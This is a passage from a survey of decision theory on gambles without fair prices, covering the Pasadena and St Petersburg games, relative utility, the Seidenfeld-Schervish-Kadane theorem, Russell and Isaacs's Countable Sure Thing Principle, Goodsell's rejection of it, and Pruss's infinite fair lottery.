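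The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, which gives a reason for the earlier figure of 69 cents. Under a standard theorem of probability, two conditions together guarantee a weak expectation. First, if we leave out all gains and losses larger than *N* dollars, the remaining contributions must approach a fixed total as *N* grows. In the Pasadena game the larger payoffs come on later flips, so this means adding the contributions in flip order. Second, *N* times the chance of a gain or loss larger than *N* dollars must shrink to zero. The chance of a Pasadena payoff larger than 2^n/*n* is 1/2^n, so the product is 1/*n*, which shrinks to zero. In the St Petersburg game the product is 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 for every *n*, and there is no weak expectation.

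Easwaran's rule favours playing the Pasadena game over not playing. It also values the Altadena game at 1.69 dollars and so ranks it above the Pasadena game, even when the two are played with different coins. Oddly, the rule gives the Pasadena game a fair price even though that game has no expected value, but still gives none to the St Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite.

The price holds only if both sides fix the number of plays in advance. Easwaran pointed out that a player who can decide after each play whether to continue is almost certain to reach any profit she likes, whatever fixed price she pays per play. For any large number of plays chosen beforehand, the average payoff is likely to be close to ln 2, but as play continues, an occasional enormous payoff moves the average far from ln 2. A player who is free to stop can wait for a favourable one and then leave.

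It also takes a great many plays for the average to become reliable. Over a million plays, there is still about a 6 per cent chance that at least one gain or loss exceeds a million dollars. One such payoff would move the average by more than a dollar, which is more than the whole price. It is hard to see why someone who will play once should care about such an average. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, makes this case with a modified Pasadena game, whose weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what one play is worth.

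Other games have no weak expectation. In Paul Bartha's Arroyo game, the player wins *n* + 1 dollars if *n* is odd and loses *n* + 1 dollars if *n* is even, and each *n* has probability 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). So the player wins 2 dollars with probability 1/2, loses 3 with probability 1/6, wins 4 with probability 1/12, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, the same terms as in the Pasadena game. But the chance of winning or losing more than *N* dollars is 1/*N*, so *N* times that chance stays at 1 instead of shrinking to 0, and the average over many plays never settles.

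In 2014 Easwaran proposed a second rule that does cover the Arroyo game. It keeps the first condition, that a game's value is the limit, as *N* grows, of the total we get by leaving out payoffs larger than *N*. It replaces the second condition with a milder one, which ensures that adding a dollar to every payoff adds a dollar to the value. This rule also gives the Arroyo game a value of ln 2. But unlike the first rule, it isn't based on what repeated play would pay, and Meacham notes that Easwaran had no principled argument for it and remained agnostic about whether to accept it.

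### Measuring one game against two others

In *Taking stock of infinite value*, Bartha (2007) gave up the idea that each option has a utility of its own, and instead measured an option against a better one and a worse one. If the option has an ordinary utility of 10, the better one 20 and the worse one 0, it lies halfway between them, so its relative utility is 0.5. The paper deals mainly with Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any worldly loss.

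When options have no ordinary utilities, we compare them using a lottery instead of subtraction. We find the probability *p* at which the option we are measuring is exactly as good as a lottery that gives a *p* chance of a better option and otherwise a worse one. Suppose we are measuring the Petrograd game, the worse option is the St Petersburg game, and the better option is a game that pays two dollars more than the St Petersburg game on every run. For Lin, the Petrograd game is exactly as good as an even chance of the other two, so its relative utility is 0.5, although none of the three games has a price.

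Relative utility is less useful when the better option is worth far more than the option being measured. Suppose the better option is a St Petersburg ticket and the worse one is nothing. Lin prefers any chance of the ticket, even one in a billion, to a dollar, so the dollar's relative utility must be zero. Two dollars also get zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the oddity that two options can have the same relative utility even though a person strictly prefers one of them.

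Meacham's more basic complaint is that the theory gives no advice to people who do not yet know what they prefer. To find the relative utility of the Pasadena game, Lin must first say which lotteries she would exchange for it, which is what she wanted to find out. Bartha's *Making Do Without Expectations* (2016) took up the Pasadena game directly, and Colyvan and Hájek replied that relative utilities, like relative expectations, only partly solve these problems.

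### Lauwers and Vallentyne's ranges

In 2016 Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne combined Colyvan's rule with Easwaran's first one. They took the difference between two games outcome by outcome, as Colyvan did, and then the weak expectation of that difference. The combined rule can rank games that neither rule can rank alone. Suppose Lin can choose either a St Petersburg ticket or the same ticket plus a round of the Pasadena game. Colyvan's rule cannot rank these options, because the difference between them is a Pasadena payoff, which has no expected value. Easwaran's cannot either, because each option includes a St Petersburg ticket and so has no weak expectation. But the difference has a weak expectation of ln 2, which is positive, so the combined rule ranks the ticket with the Pasadena round higher.

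Their other addition was to let a comparison yield a range instead of a single number. Meacham illustrates it with a variant of the Pasadena game that keeps the sizes of the payoffs but changes some of the signs. The payoffs are positive until the running total of the contributions is about to pass 2, then negative until it is about to fall below 1, then positive again, and so on. The first four payoffs are 2, 2, 2.67 and −4 dollars. The total keeps moving between 1 and 2 and never settles, so the game has no weak expectation. But every large enough sample of its contributions adds up to more than a dollar, so it would be odd to conclude that the game is no better than nothing.

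With a range of 1 to 2, the game is better than any sure sum below 1 dollar and worse than any sum above 2 dollars. At a price of 1.50 dollars, the range for the game's payoff minus the price runs from −0.50 to 0.50, so neither buying nor refusing is better. The lack of a fair price is milder here than in Lin's case. Her ticket is worth more than every finite sum, whereas for this game only the prices between 1 and 2 dollars are neither too high nor too low.

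If Lin compares a Petrograd ticket on either the silver or the copper coin with a St Petersburg ticket on the other, the average difference over many plays does not settle on any value, so the combined rule still does not establish that the Petrograd ticket is better.

Meacham's own theory deals with this by ignoring the coins. It sorts each game's payoffs from lowest to highest and compares those at the same place in the order. The lowest half of the St Petersburg outcomes pays 2 dollars, the next quarter 4 and the next eighth 8. The corresponding Petrograd payoffs are 3, 5 and 9, so the Petrograd game is ahead by a dollar at every place, even if the two games use different coins. The theory can also compare games whose coins have different odds. If the coin in a St Petersburg game lands heads only 40 per cent of the time, long games are more common, so the game's sorted payoffs are never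 lower than those of the ordinary game and are often higher.

On this approach, two tickets with the same chances of the same payoffs are always equally good. Later theories that rank prospects by stochastic dominance share this feature. Lauwers and Vallentyne rejected the principle, although it seems obvious for somebody who cares only about money. They did so partly because of a theorem that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had published in 2009.

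### Three tickets with the same odds

Let Z be the payoff of a St Petersburg ticket. Ticket X pays 2 dollars if a separate fair coin lands heads and twice Z if it lands tails. Ticket Y pays twice Z if the same coin lands heads and 2 dollars if it lands tails.

X has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 dollars. Otherwise it pays twice Z, which is 4 dollars half of the time, 8 a quarter of the time and so on, so overall X pays 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Those are the odds of the St Petersburg game. The same goes for Y, and X, Y and Z are therefore three tickets with identical chances of identical payoffs. Together, though, X and Y always pay 2 dollars more than two copies of Z:

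| Separate coin | Z | X | Y | X + Y | Z + Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $2 | $2 | $4 | $6 | $4 |
| Tails | $2 | $4 | $2 | $6 | $4 |
| Heads | $16 | $2 | $32 | $34 | $32 |
| Tails | $16 | $32 | $2 | $34 | $32 |

Suppose that a ticket's value depends only on its odds, and that two tickets together are worth the sum of their values. If X, Y and Z are each worth *v*, then X and Y together are worth 2*v*. But X and Y together always pay the same as two copies of Z plus 2 dollars, so they are also worth 2*v* + 2. No finite *v* makes these amounts equal. An infinite *v* does, but only because adding 2 dollars then makes no difference, so a Petrograd ticket would be no better than a St Petersburg ticket.

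This is a sharper form of the gain that Csörgő and Simons found when two players pool their winnings. If one person holds X, another holds Y, and they split the total, each receives Z + 1 dollars, which is the Petrograd payoff.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane did not need to assume that tickets have numerical values. Their theorem is about preferences, and Meacham gives a simplified version of the argument, which runs as follows for these three tickets:

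1. The odds are the same, so Lin is indifferent between X and Z, and between Z and Y.
2. If she is indifferent between two tickets, then receiving one and having to pay out the other's prize is as good to her as nothing. So X − Z is as good as nothing, and so is Z − Y.
3. Both are as good as nothing, so she is indifferent between X − Z and Z − Y.
4. By the same rule as in step 2, the difference between these two is as good as nothing. But that difference is X + Y − 2Z, which is 2 dollars on every run.

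Nobody who likes money thinks a certain 2 dollars is as good as nothing, so something in the argument has to go.

### What the theorem puts in doubt

One assumption that could be dropped is unbounded utility, which the three-ticket result makes harder to keep. If utility has a ceiling, the contradiction does not arise. The person from the 1970s debate who gives *x* dollars a utility of 1 − 1/*x* values each of the three tickets at 3 dollars. For this person, two copies of Z are worth 6 dollars, and X and Y together are worth about 8.49. Someone cautious about money would value the pair above the sum of its parts, because X and Y can never both pay a small prize when Z is large.

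Lin is neutral about risk, and for ordinary gambles the value of a pair is always the sum of the two values. The theorem shows that this rule can fail for gambles with no expected value. Suppose Lin holds X and Y, and a dealer offers her a ticket that pays Z, plus a cent, for X. Z has the same odds as X, so she accepts for the extra cent. The dealer then offers her a second copy of Z, plus another cent, for Y, and she accepts again. She now has 2Z plus 2 cents. Had she kept X and Y, she would have had 2Z plus 2 dollars, so the trades lose her 1.98 dollars on every possible run.

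She can avoid the loss by judging everything she holds together rather than one ticket at a time. But then a ticket's worth to her depends on which other tickets she holds, so X no longer has a value of its own, even in terms of other tickets. Some of the people who proved the theorem have since kept the assumption that the values of tickets add. In *When No Price Is Right* (2022), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues assume that preferences are linear so that a form of expected utility can still represent them.

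Anyone who keeps the rule that values add has to give up the principle that only the odds of each prize matter. If values add, the advantages of X over Z and of Y over Z must total 2 dollars, and since heads and tails are alike, each advantage must be 1 dollar. Lin should then pay up to a dollar to exchange Z for X, a ticket with exactly the same chances of the same prizes. Meacham finds this incredible. If Lin cares only about money, all that can matter to her is how much she might get and how likely she is to get it, and these are the same for X and Z.

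Meacham keeps the principle and rejects step 3. A person may have no preference between two options because they are equally good, or because there is no ranking between them. X − Z pays Z dollars on tails and costs Z − 2 dollars on heads, so it combines an unlimited expected gain with an unlimited expected loss. Lin may well have no preference between X − Z and nothing, but that doesn't show they are equally good. If they were, adding a dollar to X − Z would make her prefer it, but she might still have no preference.

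Step 3 needs equality. To see why, let D be a ticket that pays nothing on heads and twice Z on tails. Lin has as little ground for ranking D − Z against nothing as for ranking X − Z against nothing. But she can rank X − Z above D − Z, because it pays 2 dollars more on heads and the same on tails. So two options can both be unranked against nothing without being equally good, and the argument fails before it reaches the certain 2 dollars.

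This answer gives up completeness, which mattered little for Lin's missing price but is needed for the contradiction here. There is therefore a good case that this answer has the smallest drawbacks, provided that a person who goes only by the odds has no other reason to regret giving up completeness.

Ticket D provides one. It is a St Petersburg ticket followed by double or nothing on a fair coin. Both D and Z pay 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. In the remaining half of cases Z pays 2 dollars and D pays nothing. Going by the odds, Lin must prefer Z and turn down the chance to play double or nothing. But if she knew that Z would pay, say, 16 dollars, D would be an even chance of 32 dollars or nothing, which is worth 16 dollars to her. The same is true for every amount Z could pay, so she would think the bet fair if she knew the amount, yet she refuses it when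 she doesn't.

Meacham accepts this and argues that our trust in double-or-nothing bets does not carry over to infinitely many of them. Suppose we replace a guaranteed dollar with an even chance of 2 dollars or nothing, then replace the 2 dollars with an even chance of 4 or nothing, and so on without end. Each replacement is fair, but after infinitely many of them we have nothing, with probability one.

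But that example stakes the same dollar repeatedly, while ticket D stakes each possible prize only once. Someone can agree that an endless run of fair bets on one dollar is ruinous and still think that a single fair bet, whatever the prize, should leave Lin no worse off.

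## 2021: the missing price as a fault in preferences

The ranking rules proposed from 2004 to 2016 were designed to give advice that suits Lin's attitude to money. In the rest of *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs argue that the attitude itself is at fault. Someone who has no fair price for a St Petersburg ticket will also make choices that leave her worse off for certain. Russell and Isaacs call those choices irrational for the same reasons decision theorists already give for using expected utility in ordinary gambles.

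### New kinds of value

A gamble may lack a price simply because nothing of the right value exists, as when no coin is worth a sixth of a dollar. Russell and Isaacs define when we can fill such a gap. A person's preferences satisfy their Extended Outcome Principle if we can add new outcomes and extend the preferences to cover them, so that every gamble is exactly as good as some sure outcome. The extended preferences must keep all the old ones unchanged, treat gambles with finitely many outcomes in the standard way, and respect dominance.

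The die bet passes the test because we can imagine a coin exactly as good as the bet. Lin's ticket fails because any outcome as good as the ticket would be better than all its prizes and so, by dominance, better than the ticket itself. An infinite price is too high for the same reason.

The same is true if the added outcome is a hyperreal number, or a surreal number from a still larger system of infinite and infinitely small quantities. Many theories of choice give each outcome a utility, calculate a utility for each gamble from these, and rank gambles by the results. If that worked for Lin, we could treat the utilities as new outcomes and fill the gap, which we have just seen is impossible. A defender of exotic numbers could insist that the ticket's number only records where the ticket ranks, and that nothing could be worth that much for certain, but then the number could not serve as a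 price.

That is a problem for people who build such theories, but Russell and Isaacs grant that it isn't obviously a problem for Lin. She might manage with Colyvan's rule and its successors, which compare games without giving each a number.

### A trip to Long Beach

Lin wins the ticket in the eBay auction. Call it ticket A. She then sees an advertisement from someone in Long Beach who owns ticket B, for a St Petersburg game with a different coin. The owner wants to exchange B for another St Petersburg ticket and will add 100 dollars. The return fare is 50 dollars, so Lin would gain 50 dollars and still have a ticket just like her own. She has three possible plans:

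| Plan | What Lin ends up with | If B turns out to pay $16 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | A | A |
| Go and trade | B + $50 | $66 |
| Go and keep her ticket | A − $50 | A − $50 |

At home she ranks going and trading first, staying second, and going but keeping her ticket last. So she sets out. On the owner's porch she checks her phone and reads that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, which makes B worth 16 dollars. The trade would now bring her 116 dollars, but she values ticket A above any finite sum, so she refuses and goes home with it, having spent 50 dollars for nothing.

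As with Chalmers's envelopes, she would have made the same choice after any other result. So whatever the result, she ends up with A minus 50 dollars when she could have had A. She cannot excuse this by saying that every plan was bad, as she could with McGee's bets, because no plan beats staying at home.

The story assumes that Lin prefers B plus 50 dollars to A. If she doesn't, completeness implies that she likes A at least as much as B plus 50 dollars, so she prefers A plus 50 dollars to B, and the same story works with the tickets exchanged. To escape the story, she would have to deny both that she can rank every pair of gambles and that tickets with the same odds are equally good.

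Lin might instead look ahead and predict that she will keep her ticket whatever she learns. The trip would then cost her the fare and gain her nothing, so she stays at home. But Russell and Isaacs change the story so that looking ahead costs her money. The owner of B will now visit Lin unless she pays 50 dollars to prevent it. The owner will first tell her how her ticket A has turned out, and then offer her B in exchange for A and 100 dollars.

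Lin knows she will accept the trade, because any result for A will disappoint her. She would end up with B minus 100 dollars, which she now considers worse than A minus 50 dollars, so she pays 50 dollars to avoid the meeting. If she had met the owner and refused the trade, she would have kept both A and her 50 dollars.

She could also decide on a plan at the start and stick to it even when it begins to look bad. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, since decision theory would then guide her choice of plan but none of her later decisions.

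### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Lin's preferences before she learns something conflict with the ones she will have afterwards. Savage's Sure Thing Principle rules this out. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and wonders whether the next presidential election matters. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Savage thought hardly any other principle of choice was so readily accepted.

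Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, extends the reasoning to questions with an infinite list of possible answers. If the businessman would buy whichever answer he learned, that seems a strong reason to buy.

The general form of this is the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose we divide everything that might be true into separate possibilities, each with a probability above zero. If one option is at least as good as another given each possibility, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better given one of them, it is strictly better overall. There can be infinitely many possibilities, but we can always number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, because at most two can have a probability of a half or more, at most three a probability of a third or more, and so on.

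The principle goes further than dominance. If Lin knows only that ticket B pays 16 dollars, dominance does not rank it against A, which may well pay 2. But the principle requires only that she prefer A as a whole to 16 dollars, which she does.

Lin cannot satisfy it. Divide the possibilities by the flip on which B's coin first lands heads. Given each of these, B is worth a known finite sum and Lin prefers A, so the principle makes A better overall. Now divide them by the flip on which A's coin first lands heads. Given each of these, she prefers B, so B is better overall. She cannot strictly prefer each ticket to the other. (An endless run of tails has probability zero, so we can group it with any of the other possibilities.)

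This argument uses neither completeness nor the assumption that tickets with the same odds are equally good. Giving up one of those could resolve the puzzle about three tickets, but it does not help someone who wants to keep the Countable Sure Thing Principle.

Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, gets a similar conflict from two tickets that share a coin. One ticket starts with the first flip and the other with the second. Suppose the late ticket pays 16 dollars. The early ticket then pays 2 dollars if the first flip landed heads and 32 if it landed tails, which is worth 17 dollars to Lin. Whatever the late ticket pays, the early ticket is worth one dollar more. The principle therefore implies that the early ticket is better, although both tickets have the same chances of the same prizes.

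### Better than itself

Russell and Isaacs next leave out the coins and describe an option only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. This assumes that nothing else about the option matters, which Lauwers and Vallentyne denied because of the three-ticket theorem. Russell and Isaacs answer that the theorem needs unbounded utility, which the Countable Sure Thing Principle already rules out.

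In this setting the principle becomes Countable Independence, a rule about mixtures, which are gambles whose prizes may themselves be gambles. An example is a coin flip that decides which of two tickets a person gets. If we replace every part of a mixture with something at least as good, the mixture must not get worse, and if some part with a positive probability gets strictly better, the mixture must get strictly better too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed this for mixtures with finitely many parts.

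Call a prospect improper if it is better than every outcome it could have, or worse than every one. Suppose X is better than all its outcomes, and that it yields *x*₁ with probability *p*₁, *x*₂ with probability *p*₂, and so on. We can write X as a mixture in two ways, with the plus signs standing for "or":

X = *p*₁ of *x*₁ + *p*₂ of *x*₂ + *p*₃ of *x*₃ + …

X = *p*₁ of X + *p*₂ of X + *p*₃ of X + …

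The first line lists the outcomes of X. The second describes a draw in which every result is the gamble X itself, so a person who enters the draw gets X. Each part of the second line is better than the part above it, so by Countable Independence the second mixture is better than the first. But both mixtures are X, so X would have to be better than itself.

In Lin's case, a game in which she always exchanges her prize for a new, unplayed ticket should be better than a St Petersburg game, yet it only ever gives her a St Petersburg game.

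### Twice as good as the park

To find out which preferences lead to improper prospects, we need to say how fast value grows without assuming that every outcome has a numerical utility. Russell and Isaacs illustrate this with three outings: a trip to the aquarium, a trip to the park, and staying at home. Relative to staying at home, the aquarium is twice as good as the park if a person likes the park as much as a fair coin flip between the aquarium and home. If they prefer the coin flip, the aquarium is more than twice as good.

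They call preferences limited if there is no endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline. Lin's preferences are not limited, because $2, $4, $8, $16 and so on keep doubling in value relative to getting nothing.

The person who gives *x* dollars a utility of 1 − 1/*x* does have limited preferences. The baseline is 1 dollar, which has a utility of zero. Doubling a utility of 0.01 six times gives 0.64, the utility of about 2.78 dollars. No prospect is twice as good as that, because its utility would have to be 1.28 and every utility is below 1.

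Anyone without such a limit can construct an improper prospect much as Menger did, by using the members of the doubling series as prizes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Countable Independence therefore implies Limitedness.

The condition has to cover gambles as well as sure outcomes. Suppose each outcome has a main value *x* between 0 and 1 and a second value, 1/*x*, which matters only when the main values are equal. No prospect is improper. No series of sure outcomes keeps doubling either, because the main value has a ceiling. But mixtures of these outcomes can keep doubling for ever, because their expected main value can stay at a half while their expected second value grows without limit.

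### Why some infinite values survive

Limitedness allows infinite value. Relative to home, the aquarium is infinitely better than the park for a person who prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who has this preference. We can describe any gamble over the three outcomes by two numbers, the chance of the aquarium and the chance of the park. Maggie picks the gamble with the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the chance of the park only to break a tie, much as we alphabetize words by their first letter and then by their second.

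No single number can measure how much each outing is worth to her, because the aquarium would have to be worth more than any multiple of the park's value. Yet her preferences are limited. Suppose she starts with a 1 per cent chance of the park and otherwise stays home. Six doublings raise that chance to 64 per cent. The next step up is a chance of the aquarium, say 1 per cent, and six more doublings raise that to 64 per cent. The series ends there, because no chance can exceed 100 per cent. Starting with smaller chances makes the series longer, but it always ends.

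Maggie has no improper prospects either. One of her three outings is the best, and no gamble over them can be better than the best outing it might yield. Lin has no best prize, and the chances of the larger prizes together make the gamble better than any single prize.

Her problem would return if there were endlessly many outings, each infinitely better than the last, and a gamble gave some chance of every one. For any outing on the list, the gamble's chance of the next one, however small, would outweigh it, so the gamble would be better than each of its outcomes. This would be true for any positive probabilities, even if they didn't follow a pattern as they do in the St Petersburg game.

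A person with limited preferences can prefer the smallest chance of heaven to any earthly good, as long as there isn't an endless series of heavens each infinitely better than the one before. Russell concludes that Countable Independence protects rational people from the St Petersburg game but not from Pascal's wager.

### The Equivalence Theorem

Russell and Isaacs then prove that four conditions always go together. For anyone who ranks all prospects consistently, each of these implies the others:

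- The preferences satisfy Countable Independence.
- They satisfy the Extended Outcome Principle.
- They are limited and satisfy the ordinary rule for finite mixtures.
- Each outcome has a utility that is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, and the person compares gambles by the expected value of the first number, then the second, and so on.

In Maggie's case the lists have two entries. The aquarium is (1, 0), the park (0, 1) and home (0, 0). A 1 per cent chance of the aquarium has an expected utility of (0.01, 0), which beats the park because its first entry, 0.01, is more than 0. Other people's preferences may require lists with infinitely many entries, or lists that continue after an infinite series of entries has ended. Each entry has an expected value because it is bounded above and below.

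Part of the proof is simple. If Countable Independence holds, we can use the gambles as the new outcomes that fill the gaps in a person's list of prices. If the Extended Outcome Principle holds, an endless doubling series cannot exist, because it would produce a ticket better than all its prizes. Russell had already done the hardest part in 2020 by proving that limited preferences always have utilities of this kind.

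Lin's lack of a price for her ticket, even in an imaginary currency, is more than an inconvenience. The theorem connects it to the money she loses on the way to Long Beach. According to the theorem, a person's preferences leave a gap that no new outcome could fill if and only if they violate Countable Independence.

The permitted preferences can be strange. A person may care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever. The reverse, caring infinitely more about each day than about the one before, is not permitted, because the days would then grow in importance without end. Russell and Isaacs say they did not expect this result and would not try to defend it by intuition.

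If we add the axiom of continuity, which excludes preferences like Maggie's, a single bounded number replaces the list, so utility has an ordinary ceiling. The theorem therefore gives a reason for the ceiling that, unlike the older arguments, does not depend on disliking the St Petersburg game. But Russell and Isaacs see continuity as a mathematical convenience that rationality does not require. They also put little weight on the feeling that a high price for the ticket is absurd, because people judge large numbers badly. In a well-known experiment, one group offered as much to save 2,000 birds as another offered to save 20,000.

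Countable Independence does not affect how Lin ranks sure sums. She can still prefer more money to less, however large the amounts, but she has to change how she weighs large sums against small chances of getting them.

### Paying not to know

All of this depends on whether a rational person must follow the countable version of Savage's principle. Russell and Isaacs defend this version by applying the usual arguments for the finite one to Lin.

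One argument is that people who violate the principle choose plans that are sure to turn out worse than another plan, as Lin did. Another is that free information can leave them worse off. Someone who maximises expected utility in ordinary gambles never loses by getting free information before choosing, but Lin does. On the porch, before she looks at her phone, she wants to trade, and she knows that the news would stop her. If she considers the two tickets equally good, she should pay up to 100 dollars not to see it. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends breaking Savage's finite principle, accepts the similarly unwelcome consequence that more information sometimes makes a choice worse.

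A third argument is about regret. Arntzenius proposed that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, but Lin can foresee her regret before she opens any message. He also imagined a friend who shares a person's beliefs and values, learns something more, and may only give advice. It seems right to follow that advice. A friend who has seen B's result will always advise Lin to keep her ticket, but she would rather trade.

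Lin can partly answer the point about advice. A second friend, who has seen A's result but not B's, will always tell her to trade. Both friends share her values and know more than she does, but she cannot follow both. This is a reason to think that someone with her preferences cannot always defer to better-informed friends, but it is no reason to think that the preferences are sound. For someone who values the ticket at 3 dollars, a friend's advice depends on what the friend has seen, and following it never leads to a contradiction.

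The main objection to the argument from sure losses is that a person's choices at different times are like the moves of different players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had stayed loyal. On this view, Lin at home and Lin on the porch can each choose rationally and still lose money together. Arntzenius and colleagues used a similar comparison to defend people who pay to get their own ticket back.

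Russell and Isaacs reply that this objection has nothing to do with infinity, because someone who breaks Savage's finite principle can also lose through a series of choices and offer the same excuse. Anyone who accepts Lin's excuse must therefore give up a leading argument for the finite principle too. They add that the argument can be about which plans a person endorses rather than choices over time.

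Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, develops this with a choice between taking and leaving something. A third plan is to take it only if taking it is at least as good given some further information. This plan seems at least as good as simply leaving it, since it uses more knowledge. But suppose that taking it is at least as good whatever the information turns out to be, and yet leaving it is better overall, as can happen with Lin's tickets. The third plan then always leads to taking it, so it counts as worse than ignoring the information and leaving it. Russell finds this absurd. Nobody in the example makes a second decision that could undo the first.

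This makes the comparison to separate players a weak defence for Lin. She can more plausibly say that the usual arguments do not all carry over. Russell and Isaacs concede this for arguments that rely on long-run averages and for some arguments about betting. They insist only that questions with infinitely many possible answers are normal, since someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of what might be there. That reply addresses the number of answers but not the unlimited stakes attached to them in Lin's case, and the countable principle causes no trouble when the stakes are limited.

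### The authors' doubts, and a decision theory without the principle

Russell and Isaacs end by admitting that they are "not sure what to think". They were moved by McGee's chocolate bar and Methuselah's wish for a longer life before they wrote the paper, and representing utilities as lists of numbers does not help with either case. They are moved even more by cases about saving large numbers of people, where a ceiling on utility would make rationality conflict with morality as well as prudence.

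Goodsell gives such a case. Suppose the value of happy lives has a ceiling, and *n* lives already come very close to it. Compare two gambles on a fair coin:

- **With chocolate.** On heads, the world contains one happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar. On tails, 100*n* people are born, and all but *n* of them die painlessly as babies.
- **Without chocolate.** On heads, the world contains the same happy person without the bar. On tails, all 100*n* people live happily.

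If the value of *n* lives is close enough to the ceiling, saving the other 99*n* lives adds less value than the chocolate bar does, so the gamble with chocolate is better. Goodsell finds this ridiculous. A defender of the ceiling cannot reply that chocolate loses its value in a crowded world, because the bar goes to someone who is alone.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find that trouble like Lin's does not depend on expected utility either. It arises for theories on which a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a smaller good for certain, and such theories conflict with plausible dominance principles. A post on the forum LessWrong, *utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining*, uses Russell and Isaacs's arguments against the view that we should maximise the expected total of happiness. One reader replied that a utilitarian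 could adopt a bounded utility function. Such a function can still rank every sure outcome by total happiness, but it brings back the problem of Goodsell's two gambles.

Goodsell answers Russell and Isaacs by keeping unbounded utility and rejecting the countable principle. They had worried that accepting Lin's losses could undermine standard decision theory as a whole. Goodsell proves that it need not, because Savage's finite principle, completeness, dominance and the rule that only the odds matter are jointly consistent with unbounded utility. This work also appeared as the article *Decision theory unbound* (2024).

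The proof's main idea is close to the limited bank of the eighteenth century. Goodsell compares two gambles by capping every gain and loss at some amount and working out the expected values. If one gamble is at least as good as the other at every cap above a certain size, it ranks at least as good without any cap. Every finite gamble keeps its usual value, since a large enough cap makes no difference to it. Some pairs remain unranked because the gamble with the higher expected value keeps changing as the cap rises, but Goodsell proves separately that a complete ranking exists.

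So Lin's preferences can be part of a consistent theory, and Russell and Isaacs's argument has to rest on how bad her losses and her avoidance of information are. Russell thinks keeping the finite version and dropping the countable one looks unprincipled because the reasons for them are so similar, but he does not claim to know which side is right.

Goodsell's position also affects games that had seemed to cause no difficulty. The usual argument for Lin's finite prices adds up the contributions of a gamble's outcomes one at a time. With infinitely many outcomes, this never finishes, and the natural way to justify adding them all at once is the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Without that principle, Goodsell's axioms don't require Lin to value the dollar-a-flip game at its expected value of 2 dollars.

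In the ranking that uses caps, no amount of money is exactly as good as the game. With a cap of 10 dollars, the game is worth 2 dollars minus 1/512 of a dollar. Higher caps bring its value as close to 2 dollars as we like, but the value is below 2 dollars under every cap. The game therefore ranks below 2 dollars and above every smaller sum.

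## 2022: the same argument with tiny prizes and an infinite fair lottery

In every game so far that lacks a fair price, the prizes grow without limit. In *Dominance and infinite lotteries*, Pruss (2022) adapted Russell and Isaacs's argument to a wager that never pays more than one unit of utility. The wager uses a lottery that the standard theory of probability rules out.

### A ticket for every number

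The lottery has infinitely many tickets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Exactly one wins, and all have the same chance.

In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets, each ticket has a probability of 1/100. If there are infinitely many tickets, each must have probability zero, because any positive probability would add up to more than 1 over enough tickets. If each ticket had a chance of one in a billion, for example, the first two billion would have a combined probability of 2. But the standard theory includes countable additivity, the rule that if we can list events as first, second, third and so on, and no two can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Zeros add up to zero, so the probability that some ticket wins would be zero, although one is certain to win.

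The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti blamed countable additivity. As Bartha (2004) explains in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, de Finetti thought that someone who knows of nothing that favours one ticket over another should at least be allowed to treat them all alike. Countable additivity instead requires that person to put nearly all the probability on some finite set of tickets, perhaps the first million or the first trillion, without any reason to favour those tickets. De Finetti proposed to keep only finite additivity, which lets us add up the probabilities of finitely many exclusive events. Each ticket can then have probability 0 while the probability that some ticket wins is 1.

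Any finite block of tickets also has probability zero, so whatever number a person names, the winning number is higher with probability one. The price arguments rest on this fact. Other questions about the lottery are harder, such as the probability that a multiple of three wins. Finite additivity allows it to be 1/3, but Norton argues in *The Infinite Lottery* that a fair lottery should not change if we swap the labels on the tickets. We can pair the multiples of three with all the other numbers and swap the labels within each pair, so the two groups should have equal chances. Norton concludes that we must give up even finite additivity.

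Another approach gives each ticket an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Any finite block of tickets has an infinitesimal chance of containing the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* describes a theory of this kind by Sylvia Wenmackers and Leon Horsten. Below, "nearly certain" means having a probability of one or infinitesimally less than one.

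### Ticket *n* pays 1/*n*

Pruss's wager pays 1/*n* units of utility if ticket *n* wins. For Lin, the units can be dollars, if we allow fractions of a cent. She gets a dollar if ticket 1 wins, 50 cents if ticket 2 wins and one cent if ticket 100 wins.

A price of zero is too low, because it would mean that Lin is as happy with nothing as with the wager, even though the wager pays her something whichever ticket wins.

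Any positive price seems too high. Suppose she pays one cent. The wager returns half a cent or more only if one of the first 200 tickets wins, so she is nearly certain to lose at least half a cent. The same goes for any positive price *y*, since only finitely many tickets, those numbered up to 2/*y*, pay *y*/2 or more.

That leaves an infinitesimal price. But every possible prize is an ordinary positive number, so it is larger than the price. Lin would make a profit whichever ticket won, so by dominance the wager is better than the price.

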